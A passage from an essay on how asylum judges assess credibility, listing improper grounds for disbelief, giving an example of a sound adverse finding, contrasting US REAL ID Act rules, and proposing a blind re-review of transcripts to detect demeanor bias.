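- The way she looked or sounded, including a lack of visible distress.
- A credibility score, or the judge's sense of how honest applicants usually behave.
- A contradiction that the woman had no chance to explain, or that may come from the translation.
- A lack of details that she could not reasonably be expected to know or remember.
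- A lie about something else, such as her stay in Italy, unless the judge explains why it casts doubt on the detention.

The judge may still disbelieve the woman for good reasons. Suppose voice messages from the woman's phone show that she was at work in another city on the days she says she was in a cell. When the judge asks about them, the woman says her cousin had the phone, but the voice is hers. The judge can write that down, and an appeal court can check it. The judge must then decide whether the rest of the evidence still shows that the woman would be in danger if she returned.

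American immigration courts could not adopt this list without a change in the law. The REAL ID Act allows judges to consider demeanor and to rely on inconsistencies that don't go to the heart of the claim.

A judge might also appear to follow the list but still be influenced by the woman's manner, perhaps without realizing it. The tribunal could test for this by giving a random sample of its transcripts to two other judges, who would decide each case separately without seeing the applicant or the original result. If the original judge disagreed with those two much more often than they disagreed with each other, something in the hearing that the transcript doesn't show probably affected her decisions.
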